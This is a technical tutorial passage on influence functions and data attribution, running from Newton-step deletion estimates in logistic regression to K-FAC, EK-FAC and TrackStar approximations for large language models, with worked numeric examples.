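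Computing the limits takes time proportional to the number of changed examples and the number of features, however large the training set is. To save time, the calculation uses the curvature of the penalty but not that of the data, which makes the limits looser. For the four-point ridge regression with λ = 10, the limits on the shift in slope from deleting (5,1) are 0 and 0.47, and the true shift is 0.196. With λ = 1, the upper limit is 6.9, while the true shift is 0.458.

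Okumura and colleagues tested the limits with logistic regression on data sets of up to 8 million examples, adding or removing between 0.01% and 1% of the data. In most cases both limits had the same sign, which determined the class of a test example without updating the model. They also calculated leave-one-out errors for machines with the squared hinge on four data sets of 208 to 16,100 examples. Their program retrained the machine only when the limits did not determine the left-out example's class, and stopped as soon as tighter limits, computed from the partly trained solution, did. This took much less time than earlier methods for the same task.

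## Estimating deletion in logistic regression and similar models

Ridge regression has an exact deletion formula because its Hessian does not depend on the parameters, so one Newton step from the old fit reaches the new one. Logistic regression has a smooth loss, which avoids the trouble that the hinge causes, but its Hessian changes with the parameters, so one step only gets close to the new fit.

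Suppose a chess federation predicts the chance that the higher-rated player wins from the rating gap $x$, in hundreds of points. The model has one parameter:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

In the 13 recorded games, the favourite won 9 of the 12 with a gap of 100 points and lost the one with a gap of 400 points. Without a regulariser, the fit is θ = 0.145, which gives the favourite a 53.6% chance of winning at a gap of 100 points.

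With $y_i=1$ for a win by the favourite and 0 for a loss, the fitted θ solves $\sum_i(p_i-y_i)x_i=0$. No general formula gives the solution, because θ appears in several different exponentials. Here, deleting the upset happens to leave only games with the same rating gap, so we can solve for θ exactly. The favourite's chance of winning becomes 9/12, or 75%, and θ becomes log 3, or 1.099.

Each game adds $x^2p(1-p)$ to the Hessian. This term is largest for an even contest and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes certain. As θ rises from 0.145 to 1.099, the curvature from the other 12 games falls from 2.98 to 2.25. A formula that uses only the curvature at the old fit does not account for this fall.

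### What each method costs

| Method | Hessian it uses | Work for all $n$ single deletions |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | All examples, at the old fit | One factorisation and one linear solve per example |
| Newton-step estimate | All but the deleted example, at the old fit | The same, plus one dot product per example |
| Retraining | All but the deleted example, updated as θ moves | $n$ further fits |

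Here $d$ is the number of parameters, since $p$ now stands for a probability. Building the Hessian takes about $nd^2$ operations, and each linear solve takes about $d^2$. With 10,000 examples and 500 parameters, either estimate needs roughly 5 billion operations to cover all $n$ deletions. If each refit took five Newton steps, retraining would need about 25,000 times as many operations. Starting each refit from the old parameters saves steps but still requires $n$ fits.

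Analysts most want to measure the points with a very large influence. Breheny says in lecture notes on advanced regression that one-step estimates are usually good but can be far off for these points.

### Deriving the Newton-step estimate

Example $i$ has the gradient $g_i=(p_i-y_i)x_i$ and adds $p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}$ to the Hessian. As in ridge regression, the objective without example $i$ has the gradient $-g_i$ at the fit, so one Newton step on it moves the parameters by

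$$\bigl(H-p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}g_i .$$

The Sherman-Morrison identity applies again, with $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}\,x_i$ in place of $x_i$. The result is

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i .$$

The Newton-step estimate is therefore the first-order estimate divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the generalised leverage. The first-order estimate is 95% of the Newton-step estimate at a leverage of 0.05, half at 0.5, and a tenth at 0.9.

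The upset supplies 3.68 of the total curvature of 6.66, so its leverage is 0.55. The table shows what each method predicts when the federation deletes the upset.

| Method | Shift in θ | Favourite's chance at 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | +0.385 | 63.0% |
| Newton-step estimate | +0.860 | 73.2% |
| Retraining | +0.953 | 75.0% |

The Newton step recovers 90% of the true shift, while the first-order estimate recovers 40%. A second Newton step, with the curvature recomputed where the first step ended, brings the estimated shift to 0.951.

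For an ordinary game, the two estimates are almost the same. Deleting one of the favourite's wins at 100 points, with a leverage of 0.037, lowers θ by 0.071. The first-order estimate is 0.070 and the Newton step is 0.072. The first-order estimate has two errors, one from leaving the deleted game in the Hessian and one from treating the remaining curvature as constant. It is slightly closer here because these errors partly cancel, whereas dividing by $1-h_i$ removes only the first.

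Unlike leverage in ridge regression, $h_i$ depends on the labels, because the labels affect the fitted probabilities. If the favourite had won the 400-point game, the fit would be θ = 1.12 and the fitted probability of that result would be 99%. The game's leverage would then be 0.07 instead of 0.55, with the same input. An extreme input has high leverage only if its fitted probability is not close to 0 or 1.

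The same derivation covers other models in which the prediction depends on the inputs through $x^{\top}\theta$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ becomes the second derivative of the loss with respect to $x^{\top}\theta$, as in Wang and colleagues' formula for smooth losses. In Poisson regression, this second derivative is the fitted count. In a logistic model with several classes, each example adds a slightly more complicated term to the Hessian, and a small matrix replaces $1-h_i$.

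### An old diagnostic in statistical software

Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that logistic regression fits are extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme inputs. He built his diagnostics from quantities that the fitting program already computes, so they take little extra computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit him with observing that the Newton step is remarkably accurate at estimating the effect of deleting a single example.

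Analysts can still request his diagnostics with one option in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*. One of them, which *Regression Diagnostics*, another page of SAS documentation, bases on the same idea as Cook's distance, is

$$C_i=\frac{(y_i-p_i)^2}{p_i(1-p_i)}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

It equals the squared Newton-step shift, weighted by the Hessian. It is 4.9 for the upset and below 0.05 for every other game.

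### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step is less convenient when an analyst deletes several examples, because it uses the Hessian computed on only the remaining examples. Each new group of deleted examples therefore needs its own matrix inverse, and the step for a group is not the sum of the single-example steps.

Rubinstein and Hopkins keep the sum and accept a further approximation. Their rescaled influence function for one example is its Newton-step estimate, and for a group $T$ they add these up:

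$$\theta_{-T}-\theta\approx\sum_{i\in T}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}$$

Each term depends only on the original fit and its own example, so the scores are additive. An analyst can compute them once and reuse them for any group. To find the 50 examples with the largest estimated combined effect on a prediction, the analyst only needs to sort the individual scores. But the sum leaves out how deleting one example changes the effect of deleting another.

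They tested the method on two-class problems with lightly penalised logistic regression. The inputs were word counts for the emails and, for the other data, features from a pre-trained neural network that they left unchanged.

| Data | Parameters | Examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
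| Photographs of trucks and cars | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Sound recordings, natural or artificial | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Emails, spam or not | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

On all but the film reviews, they removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training set and retrained to a very strict stopping criterion. Some groups were random, while others contained similar examples or examples with extreme scores. They compared estimated and true changes in test predictions, test loss, and the loss on the full training set, including the removed examples.

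Rubinstein and Hopkins plot these estimates against the results of retraining. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect agreement and match the full Newton step, while the first-order estimates are usually too small. The rescaled estimates are visibly imperfect for the sound recordings, and they become less accurate for the film reviews when the researchers keep only a small part of the data.

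Earlier researchers had noticed that first-order estimates often rank deletions well despite getting their size wrong. Rescaling explains this because, if all the examples have similar leverage, dividing by $1-h_i$ multiplies every score by about the same number and leaves the order unchanged. For the cats and dogs, however, the relationship between the first-order estimate and the true effect depended on how the groups were chosen, and larger estimates did not always mean larger effects.

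Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data for trucks and cars, then estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. The first-order estimate tended to be too small, and the rescaled estimate was much closer. An auditor who uses first-order scores to look for planted examples could therefore underrate the influential ones. They do not claim that rescaling is a secure defence, since they tested only a simple attack.

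### What guarantees a good Newton step

Most earlier proofs that the Newton step is accurate required the curvature to stay above a fixed positive level for all parameter values. Logistic regression without a penalty doesn't meet this requirement, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow and the predictions become certain. A penalty provides a minimum curvature, but in practice this minimum is usually so small that the resulting error bounds are useless. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) calculate in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the older bound grows as data are added with a typical penalty.

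They replace the global requirement with conditions near the Newton-step estimate. In the simplest version, these are:

- Within a distance $r$ of the estimate, the remaining objective has curvature of at least $1/C$ in every direction.
- Between the old fit and the estimate, the change in the Hessian, multiplied by the Newton step, never exceeds a length $B$.
- The product $BC$ is less than $r$.

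The remaining objective then has a local minimum within $BC$ of the estimate. If the objective is convex, that minimum is the retrained fit. The proof first shows that the gradient left over after the step is at most $B$. Beyond a distance $BC$, the curvature outweighs this gradient, so the objective slopes upwards and the minimum must lie closer.

The chess model satisfies these conditions. The curvature of the 12 remaining games falls from 2.98 to 2.35 along the step, and multiplying the difference by the step length of 0.860 gives $B=0.54$. Within 0.3 of the estimate, the curvature is at least 2.01, so $C$ is about 0.50. The retrained θ must therefore lie within 0.27 of the Newton-step estimate, and the actual distance is 0.09. An analyst can compute the 0.27 limit without retraining, although checking the curvature throughout a region is harder with many parameters.

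### How the errors scale

Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the two estimates by working out their errors for logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features. They assume that $n$ is much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of deleted examples. The table gives the average rates over random deletions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | One deletion | $k$ deletions |
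|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | $\sqrt d/n$ | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |
| Error of the Newton step | $d/n^2$ | $kd/n^2$ |
| Gap between the two estimates | $d^{3/2}/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the Newton step's error is small compared with the gap, so the gap approximately equals the error of the first-order estimate.

For one deletion, the error relative to the size of the shift is about $d/n$ for the first-order estimate and $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, these are roughly 0.1% and 0.01%, so either estimate would be accurate enough for most purposes.

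For $k$ random deletions, the proportional error becomes $(k+d)/n$ for the first-order estimate and $\sqrt{kd}/n$ for the Newton step. The part of the first-order error that grows with $k$ comes from the curvature, since removing a fraction of the data also removes about that fraction of the curvature. Rescaling each example separately does not correct for this. Multiplying the sum of the rescaled scores by $n/(n-k)$ does, making the estimate about as accurate as the Newton step for random groups while keeping the scores additive. If the group is instead chosen to maximize the error, the rates no longer show an advantage for the Newton step once $k$ reaches about $d$.

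The theory covers only the length of the error, not its direction, so it does not directly give the error in a particular prediction. For a non-convex model, it shows that a local minimum exists near the Newton step, but retraining may reach a different minimum.

### When parameters are numerous

The proportional error of $d/n$ also follows from the leverages. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, $d$, so their average is $d/n$. A penalty lowers this sum, called the effective degrees of freedom.

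If there are half as many parameters as examples and no penalty, the average leverage stays at 0.5 as the data set grows, so the first-order estimate does not improve. The Newton step's error of $\sqrt d/n$ would still shrink. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their rates only for $n$ much larger than $d^2$, but conjecture that the rates for random deletions also hold when $d$ is a fixed, small enough fraction of $n$. Their simulation, with 512 parameters and 65,536 examples, is outside the proven range, and the Newton step was still substantially more accurate there.

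In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for penalised models with normally distributed features, where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. The first-order estimate of the change in a query's loss approaches $1-h_i$ times the true change. Their alternative evaluates the loss at the Newton-step parameters, which also avoids treating the loss as linear.

They tested both estimates with logistic regression on simulated data with twice as many parameters as examples. They measured agreement with the true ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With a weak penalty, τ was about 1.00 for the Newton-step version and 0.88 for the first-order estimate. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, τ was 1 for both. The reported degrees of freedom imply an average leverage of about 0.69 with the weak penalty and 0.05 with the strong one.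 The ratio of parameters to examples was the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide when the penalty is strong.

Koh and Liang had earlier found that first-order estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits. The model had about 7,800 parameters, or 0.14 per training image. Its penalty may help explain the close match despite this ratio, as may the many pixels at the edges of such images that are always blank.

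With many parameters, an example's influence also depends more on the rest of the data. In the classical setting, the influence converges to a function of the example alone as $n$ grows. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* explains that this no longer happens when $d$ is comparable to $n$, although the overall distribution of influences still becomes predictable. In its logistic simulations with two examples per parameter, most examples had low or moderate influence. Average influence was highest for examples near the decision boundary of the model trained without them.

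### Choosing a method

The Newton step can fail even when leverage is low. Suppose the federation has only ten games, all with a gap of 100 points, and the favourite lost one. That game has a leverage of 0.1, and the Newton step predicts that deleting it raises θ by 1.11. But the favourite won the remaining games, so the likelihood keeps increasing as θ grows, and the refitted θ is infinite. A second Newton step reveals the problem because it adds another 1.04, almost as much as the first. For the 400-point upset, the second step was only about a tenth of the first.

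For single deletions, a reasonable procedure is to compute all the leverages and then choose as follows:

1. Use the first-order estimate if the example's leverage is below about 0.05, which keeps the gap to the Newton step under about 5%. If $d/n$ is below 0.05, this covers the typical example, but a few may still have high leverage.
2. Use the Newton-step estimate if the leverage is between about 0.05 and 0.5. Make it the default for the whole data set if $d/n$ is above 0.05, unless a strong penalty keeps the average leverage below that level.
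3. Retrain if the leverage is above about 0.5, or if a second Newton step is more than about a tenth of the first. If $d/n$ is close to 1 or higher and the penalty is weak, also retrain without a few randomly chosen examples to check the Newton-step estimates.

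## Approximating the calculation for large neural networks

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. For a logistic regression with 500 parameters, that is 250,000 entries, which a laptop can factorise in a fraction of a second. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

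The size of the training set is a second obstacle. The calculation needs a separate gradient for each example, with one entry per parameter. For GPT-2, each gradient takes up half a gigabyte, so the gradients of a million examples would fill 500 terabytes.

### The order of work

Nobody needs the whole inverse Hessian, or all the gradients at once. Working backward from a query, as described earlier, takes one linear solve however many training examples there are to score:

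1. Compute the query's gradient, $\nabla q$.
2. Solve $Hu=\nabla q$ for $u$, which has one entry per parameter.
3. Compute each training example's gradient in turn, take its dot product with $u$, keep that number and discard the gradient.

Memory only has to hold a few vectors the size of the model. The third step still takes a lot of compute, because computing an example's gradient takes about as much as training on it once. But the training gradients do not depend on the query, so an analyst with many queries can make a single pass through the data and take the dot product of each gradient with every query's $u$, provided that all the $u$ vectors fit in memory.

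### Solving the system by repeated products

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the objective's gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. To compute it without forming $H$, software takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$ and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the parameters. This takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The conjugate gradient method uses these products to minimize the quadratic $\tfrac12u^{\top}Hu-\nabla q^{\top}u$, whose minimum is at the solution of $Hu=\nabla q$. Each step minimizes the quadratic along a new direction, chosen so that the step does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most $p$ steps, and it often gets close much sooner. It requires positive curvature in every direction. Each product normally uses the whole training set.

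Koh and Liang found a stochastic series more practical, because each step needs only a small random batch of examples. Starting from $r_0=\nabla q$, the software repeats

$$r_j=\nabla q+(I-\alpha\hat H_j)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\hat H_j$ is an estimate of the Hessian from one batch, scaled up to the full data set, and α is a small step size. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}\nabla q$.

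For the courier's prediction of a 2 km delivery, $\nabla q=2$ and $H=10$, so the exact value of $H^{-1}\nabla q$ is 0.2. With α = 0.05 and the full Hessian, the successive values of $\alpha r_j$ are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and each step halves the remaining error. Multiplying 0.2 by the slow trip's gradient of −6 gives the estimated change of −1.2 minutes found earlier.

The series takes far longer to converge in flat directions. The steepest direction limits α, since a larger value would make the series overshoot and diverge there. If another direction has a curvature of 0.01, the same α removes only 0.05% of the error there at each step, and halving the error takes about 1,400 steps. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, note that iterative methods often need thousands of steps for decent results. Stopping early underestimates the shift in flat directions,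 where an example can move the parameters farthest. If a direction has negative curvature, the error grows at every step and the series diverges.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping

Negative curvature is common in neural networks, even when the loss is a convex function of the network's output. For example, suppose a network has two layers that share one weight, θ, so it maps an input of 1 to θ². If the label is 4, the loss $\tfrac12(4-\theta^2)^2$ has a second derivative of −2 at θ = 1.

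This number is the sum of two parts. The curvature of the loss as a function of the output contributes 4, and the curvature of the output as a function of the parameter contributes −6. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the first part and drops the second. For a general network, leaving the regulariser aside, the two parts are

$$H=\underbrace{\sum_iJ_i^{\top}L_iJ_i}_{G}+\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2f_{ik}(\theta).$$

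Here $f_{ik}$ is the network's $k$th output for example $i$, $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $r_{ik}$ and $L_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

The dropped part is zero when the outputs are linear in the parameters, so in ridge and logistic regression $G$ is the exact curvature of the losses. The dropped part is also close to zero when the network fits every example almost perfectly, because every $r_{ik}$ is then small. Reaching a minimum does not guarantee this, because the examples' gradients can cancel one another without each being zero.

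If the loss is convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative curvature, but it can still have directions with none at all. Damping makes it invertible by adding a positive constant λ to the diagonal, so that the software solves

$$(G+\lambda I)\,u=\nabla q .$$

In a direction with curvature $c$, the solver now divides by $c+\lambda$ instead of $c$. With $\lambda = 1$, this shrinks the result by 9% where the curvature is 10, but by a factor of about 100 where it is 0.01. Damping therefore stabilizes the score but also changes its meaning, because flat directions contribute much less. Most papers on neural networks average the losses, so their $\lambda$ must be multiplied by $n$ to match a summed objective.

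### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a matrix that software can invert directly. It does this in two steps.

The first is to ignore all curvature that links one layer to another. This leaves one block per layer, but a block can still be enormous. In the 7.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, some layers have 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs. Such a layer has 68 million weights, so its block has almost 5 quadrillion entries.

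The second step uses the structure of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights. If $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is the matrix $sa^{\top}$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent, which lets two much smaller matrices stand in for the block:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx n\,(A\otimes S),\qquad A=\text{average of }aa^{\top},\quad S=\text{average of }ss^{\top}$$

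The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the software never forms the block. It arranges the layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}/n$. To estimate $S$, it draws labels from the model's predictions instead of the real labels. For the usual language-model loss, this makes the average squared gradient match the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

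K-FAC's assumption that $a$ and $s$ are independent is often poor. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two examples, one with $a=3$ and $s=1$ and the other with $a=1$ and $s=3$. The squared gradient $(as)^2$ is 9 for both, so the true average is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$. Both are 5, so it gives 25. This makes the curvature almost three times too large and therefore the estimated influence almost three times too small. If the large values occurred in the same example, the true average would be 41, but K-FAC would still give 25.

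The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, measures these averages directly. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that K-FAC finds, makes another pass through the data, and records the average squared gradient along each direction. In the one-weight case this gives exactly 9. Damping only requires adding λ to each recorded value. But the directions still come from the independence assumption, and EK-FAC cannot correct them.

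The two factors are small compared with the block, but for the Qwen layer they still hold about 370 million numbers, more than five times as many as the layer has weights.

### How Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) credit Grosse and colleagues with being the first to apply these methods to large language models, in 2023. Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. They considered only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately and hold most of a model's parameters, and they held the other parameters fixed. After fitting EK-FAC once, they could solve the system for each query with a few matrix multiplications. In their tests, the scores were about as accurate as those from the much slower stochastic series.

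Computing the training gradients then took the most compute. Doing so for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining the model, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the work. One was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses sequences that express related ideas in different words.

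The other was to process many queries in one pass. To fit the queries in memory, they replaced each layer's part of $u$ with a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer the size of the one in Qwen, the approximation takes 0.7 million numbers instead of 68 million. This let them hold hundreds of queries at once, though they still searched only a fraction of the corpus.

Grosse and colleagues found that the rank-32 scores closely matched the uncompressed ones. Sindlinger and colleagues later found less agreement when they compared rank-32 batching with two other ways of applying K-FAC to a smaller model. The rank-32 scores had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the other two methods, which correlated with each other at 0.90 or above. The comparison used only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern and does not show whether the low rank caused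 the disagreement.

### Compressing the training gradients

Instead of compressing the queries, one can compress the training gradients and keep them. Multiplying a gradient by a suitably scaled random matrix shortens it while roughly preserving its dot products with other gradients. A full-size random matrix would itself be too large to store, so the software multiplies each layer's gradient on both sides by small ones:

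$$\bar g=\Phi_L\,(sa^{\top})\,\Phi_R^{\top}$$

If each side of a layer's gradient matrix shrinks to 64 dimensions, the layer's gradient becomes 4,096 numbers. For the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradient for one example is then about 800,000 numbers instead of 6.5 billion.

Compression also makes K-FAC cheaper. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, shorten $a$ and $s$ before they estimate the factors, so that each layer needs only two 64-by-64 matrices. Their library can also compute exact dot products without compression. A sequence's gradient for a layer is a sum of terms $s_ta_t^{\top}$, one for each token, and the dot product of two such gradients is

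$$\sum_t\sum_{t'}\left(a_t^{\top}a'_{t'}\right)\left(s_t^{\top}s'_{t'}\right).$$

The software can store the vectors instead of building the gradient matrix. For the Qwen layer, this saves storage if the sequence is shorter than about 3,000 tokens. But the number of operations grows with the square of the sequence length, so the library estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs less.

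*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can either store gradients or discard them after use. Storing them helps when new queries keep arriving, because each query needs only dot products with the stored vectors. Discarding them requires little disk space and no compression, but the analyst has to choose the queries before the pass over the training data begins.

#### TrackStar

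TrackStar works only with compressed gradients. In place of the Hessian, it uses their autocorrelation matrix, the average of $\bar g\bar g^{\top}$. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the software computes one such matrix from the training examples and another from the queries, then mixes the two to reduce the weight of directions that most queries share. It multiplies every gradient by the inverse square root of the mixture, rescales the result to length 1, and takes dot products. Because both gradients in each dot product have been multiplied by the inverse square root, the full inverse is applied once.

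This matrix uses the real labels, unlike K-FAC, and can be a poor substitute for the curvature. At the courier's fit, the four trips have gradients of 1, 1, 4 and −6. Their squares sum to 54, but the Hessian is 10. Dividing the slow trip's gradient by 54 gives a shift of −0.11, while dividing it by the Hessian gives the first-order estimate of −0.6. The true shift is −1. The slow trip supplies two thirds of the 54, so a badly fitted example enlarges the matrix its gradient is divided by, which reduces its estimated influence.

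#### Gradient similarity

The simplest method replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so that $u=\nabla q$ and the score is the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, an older method, adds up these dot products over the course of training, each multiplied by the learning rate. Keeping only the term for the final parameters gives the same score, up to the learning-rate factor.

Gradient similarity needs no fitting, but it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. When Koh and Liang used this shortcut, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful.

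### What each method stores and costs

All the methods also need a gradient for every training example they search.

| Method | Stored | Computed once | Work for each query | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | A few vectors the size of the model | Nothing | Many products, each over the full data | Stopping early |
| Stochastic series | A few vectors the size of the model | Nothing | Often thousands of products on small batches | Stopping early, noise from batches |
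| K-FAC | Two factors per layer | One pass through the data and the inverses | A few matrix multiplications per layer | No links between layers, independence within them |
| EK-FAC | Eigenvectors of both factors and one value per weight | Two passes and the eigenvectors | A few matrix multiplications per layer | No links between layers, wrong directions within them |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients and one matrix per layer | One pass and the inverse square roots | One compressed gradient, then dot products | Compression, real labels in place of sampled ones |
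| Gradient similarity | Nothing, or compressed gradients | Nothing | One gradient, then dot products | No curvature |

Liu and colleagues timed their own library on four H200 graphics processors, scoring 512 sequences of 512 tokens each. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, gradient similarity processed 613 sequences per second, K-FAC 375 and EK-FAC 337. With 110 billion parameters, the rates were 6.9, 5.9 and 5.6. Using curvature therefore adds little to the processing time for a very large model if the factors are compressed. At 5.6 sequences per second, however, processing a trillion tokens would take about 11 years on the same hardware.

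Uncompressed factors require far more time and memory. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the two libraries that used them for K-FAC processed about 1.2 sequences per second, compared with 120 for the compressed version. At 7 billion parameters, one library ran out of memory and the other needed about 440 gigabytes, even when processing one sequence at a time.

### Does better curvature give better scores?

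A closer approximation to the Hessian need not give more accurate scores, because the first-order estimate is itself an approximation. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of digits. They retrained each network 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the data, then computed the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

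Better approximations of the curvature generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton version did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton version without links between layers, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, Hong and colleagues also calculated what share of the total loss of quality came from each successive approximation. The table gives these shares after 10 and 1,000 passes through the training data.

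| Approximation added | Share of curvature error, 10 passes | Share of lost score accuracy, 10 passes | Share of curvature error, 1,000 passes | Share of lost score accuracy, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton in place of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| No links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC in place of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

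Early in training, the Gauss-Newton step adds little error to the curvature but causes most of the loss in accuracy; EK-FAC adds a lot of curvature error, but the scores get slightly better. Hong and colleagues blame the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC for most of the damage to the scores, but its share never exceeds 46% in their figures. They used no damping and did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

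Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared the scores with the results of 400 retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. A method that differentiates through the whole training run, which needs much more compute, reached 0.98. Curvature error alone cannot explain this gap, since EK-FAC also leaves out the training that led to the final parameters.

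Liu and colleagues replayed short training runs of 16 updates, leaving out one of 50 sequences each time. Their rank correlations were higher.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Compression did not worsen the results on the two smaller models, but on the largest, TrackStar did better than compressed EK-FAC. These correlations cannot be compared with those of Quirke and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues kept the data order fixed and deleted single sequences from a very short training run.

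Sindlinger and colleagues used a different test. They trained models like GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the grammatical pattern or fact that a query depended on. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. On the grammatical patterns, EK-FAC scored 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%, so the eigenvalue correction made little difference despite requiring an extra pass. The test measures how well a method finds relevant sentences, not how well it predicts the effect of removing them, so it would not detect scores of the wrong size. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues in which gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC.

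### Choices an analyst should record

Two analysts can use the same method on the same model and get different rankings, so a published score should come with the settings used to compute it.

Specifying the damping requires both its value and its scale. Liu and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer, so the constant differs between layers. Some implementations add it to the two K-FAC factors separately, which does not give the same matrix as adding it to their product. Hong and colleagues instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in magnitude. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, changing the damping factor from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the share of relevant sentences by at most 1.4 percentage points on average, but other models may be more sensitive.

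If the approximation omits links between layers, a score is the sum of one term for each layer, so leaving out a layer removes its term from the score. Grosse and colleagues left out attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens. Liu and colleagues included it in their speed tests but excluded the first and last layers, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

An analyst may use one sample of the data to fit the curvature and another to search for influential examples, and should report both. A small fitting sample makes every score noisier, while a small search sample doesn't change the scores but leaves out examples. A random 1% of the corpus, for instance, has only a 1% chance of containing the most influential sequence. Sindlinger and colleagues searched about 5 million sentences. If a filter selects the search sample, it also determines which kinds of example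 can appear in the results.

Normalisation changes the scores most directly, by rescaling each gradient to length 1. This stops a few examples with huge gradients from topping every list, but it discards the size of each example's effect. The courier's model has a single parameter, so every trip would score either +1 or −1, and the slow trip would look no more influential than the others. Normalised scores can rank examples, but they do not estimate how far the model would move if you deleted one.

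## Checking what the estimate means for a neural network

In tests by Hong and colleagues, better approximations of the curvature generally gave better scores. But even with the exact Hessian, a score can differ from the result of retraining. In ridge regression, the first-order estimate approximates the leave-one-out effect. Neural networks don't meet the conditions for that result, and since 2017 researchers have disagreed about what the estimate approximates instead.

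### Conditions that neural networks break

The standard derivation makes three assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks: the objective has a single minimum, training reaches it, and the curvature there is positive in every direction.

A network with more parameters than examples can often fit the data equally well in many ways, and the starting point affects which fit training finds. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a quadratic objective that has a flat direction, where gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to where it started. After a deletion, retraining from the original starting point can therefore lead to a different minimum of the same objective than continuing from the fitted parameters. The influence function describes a small move away from the fitted parameters, so it is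 closer to continued training than to retraining.

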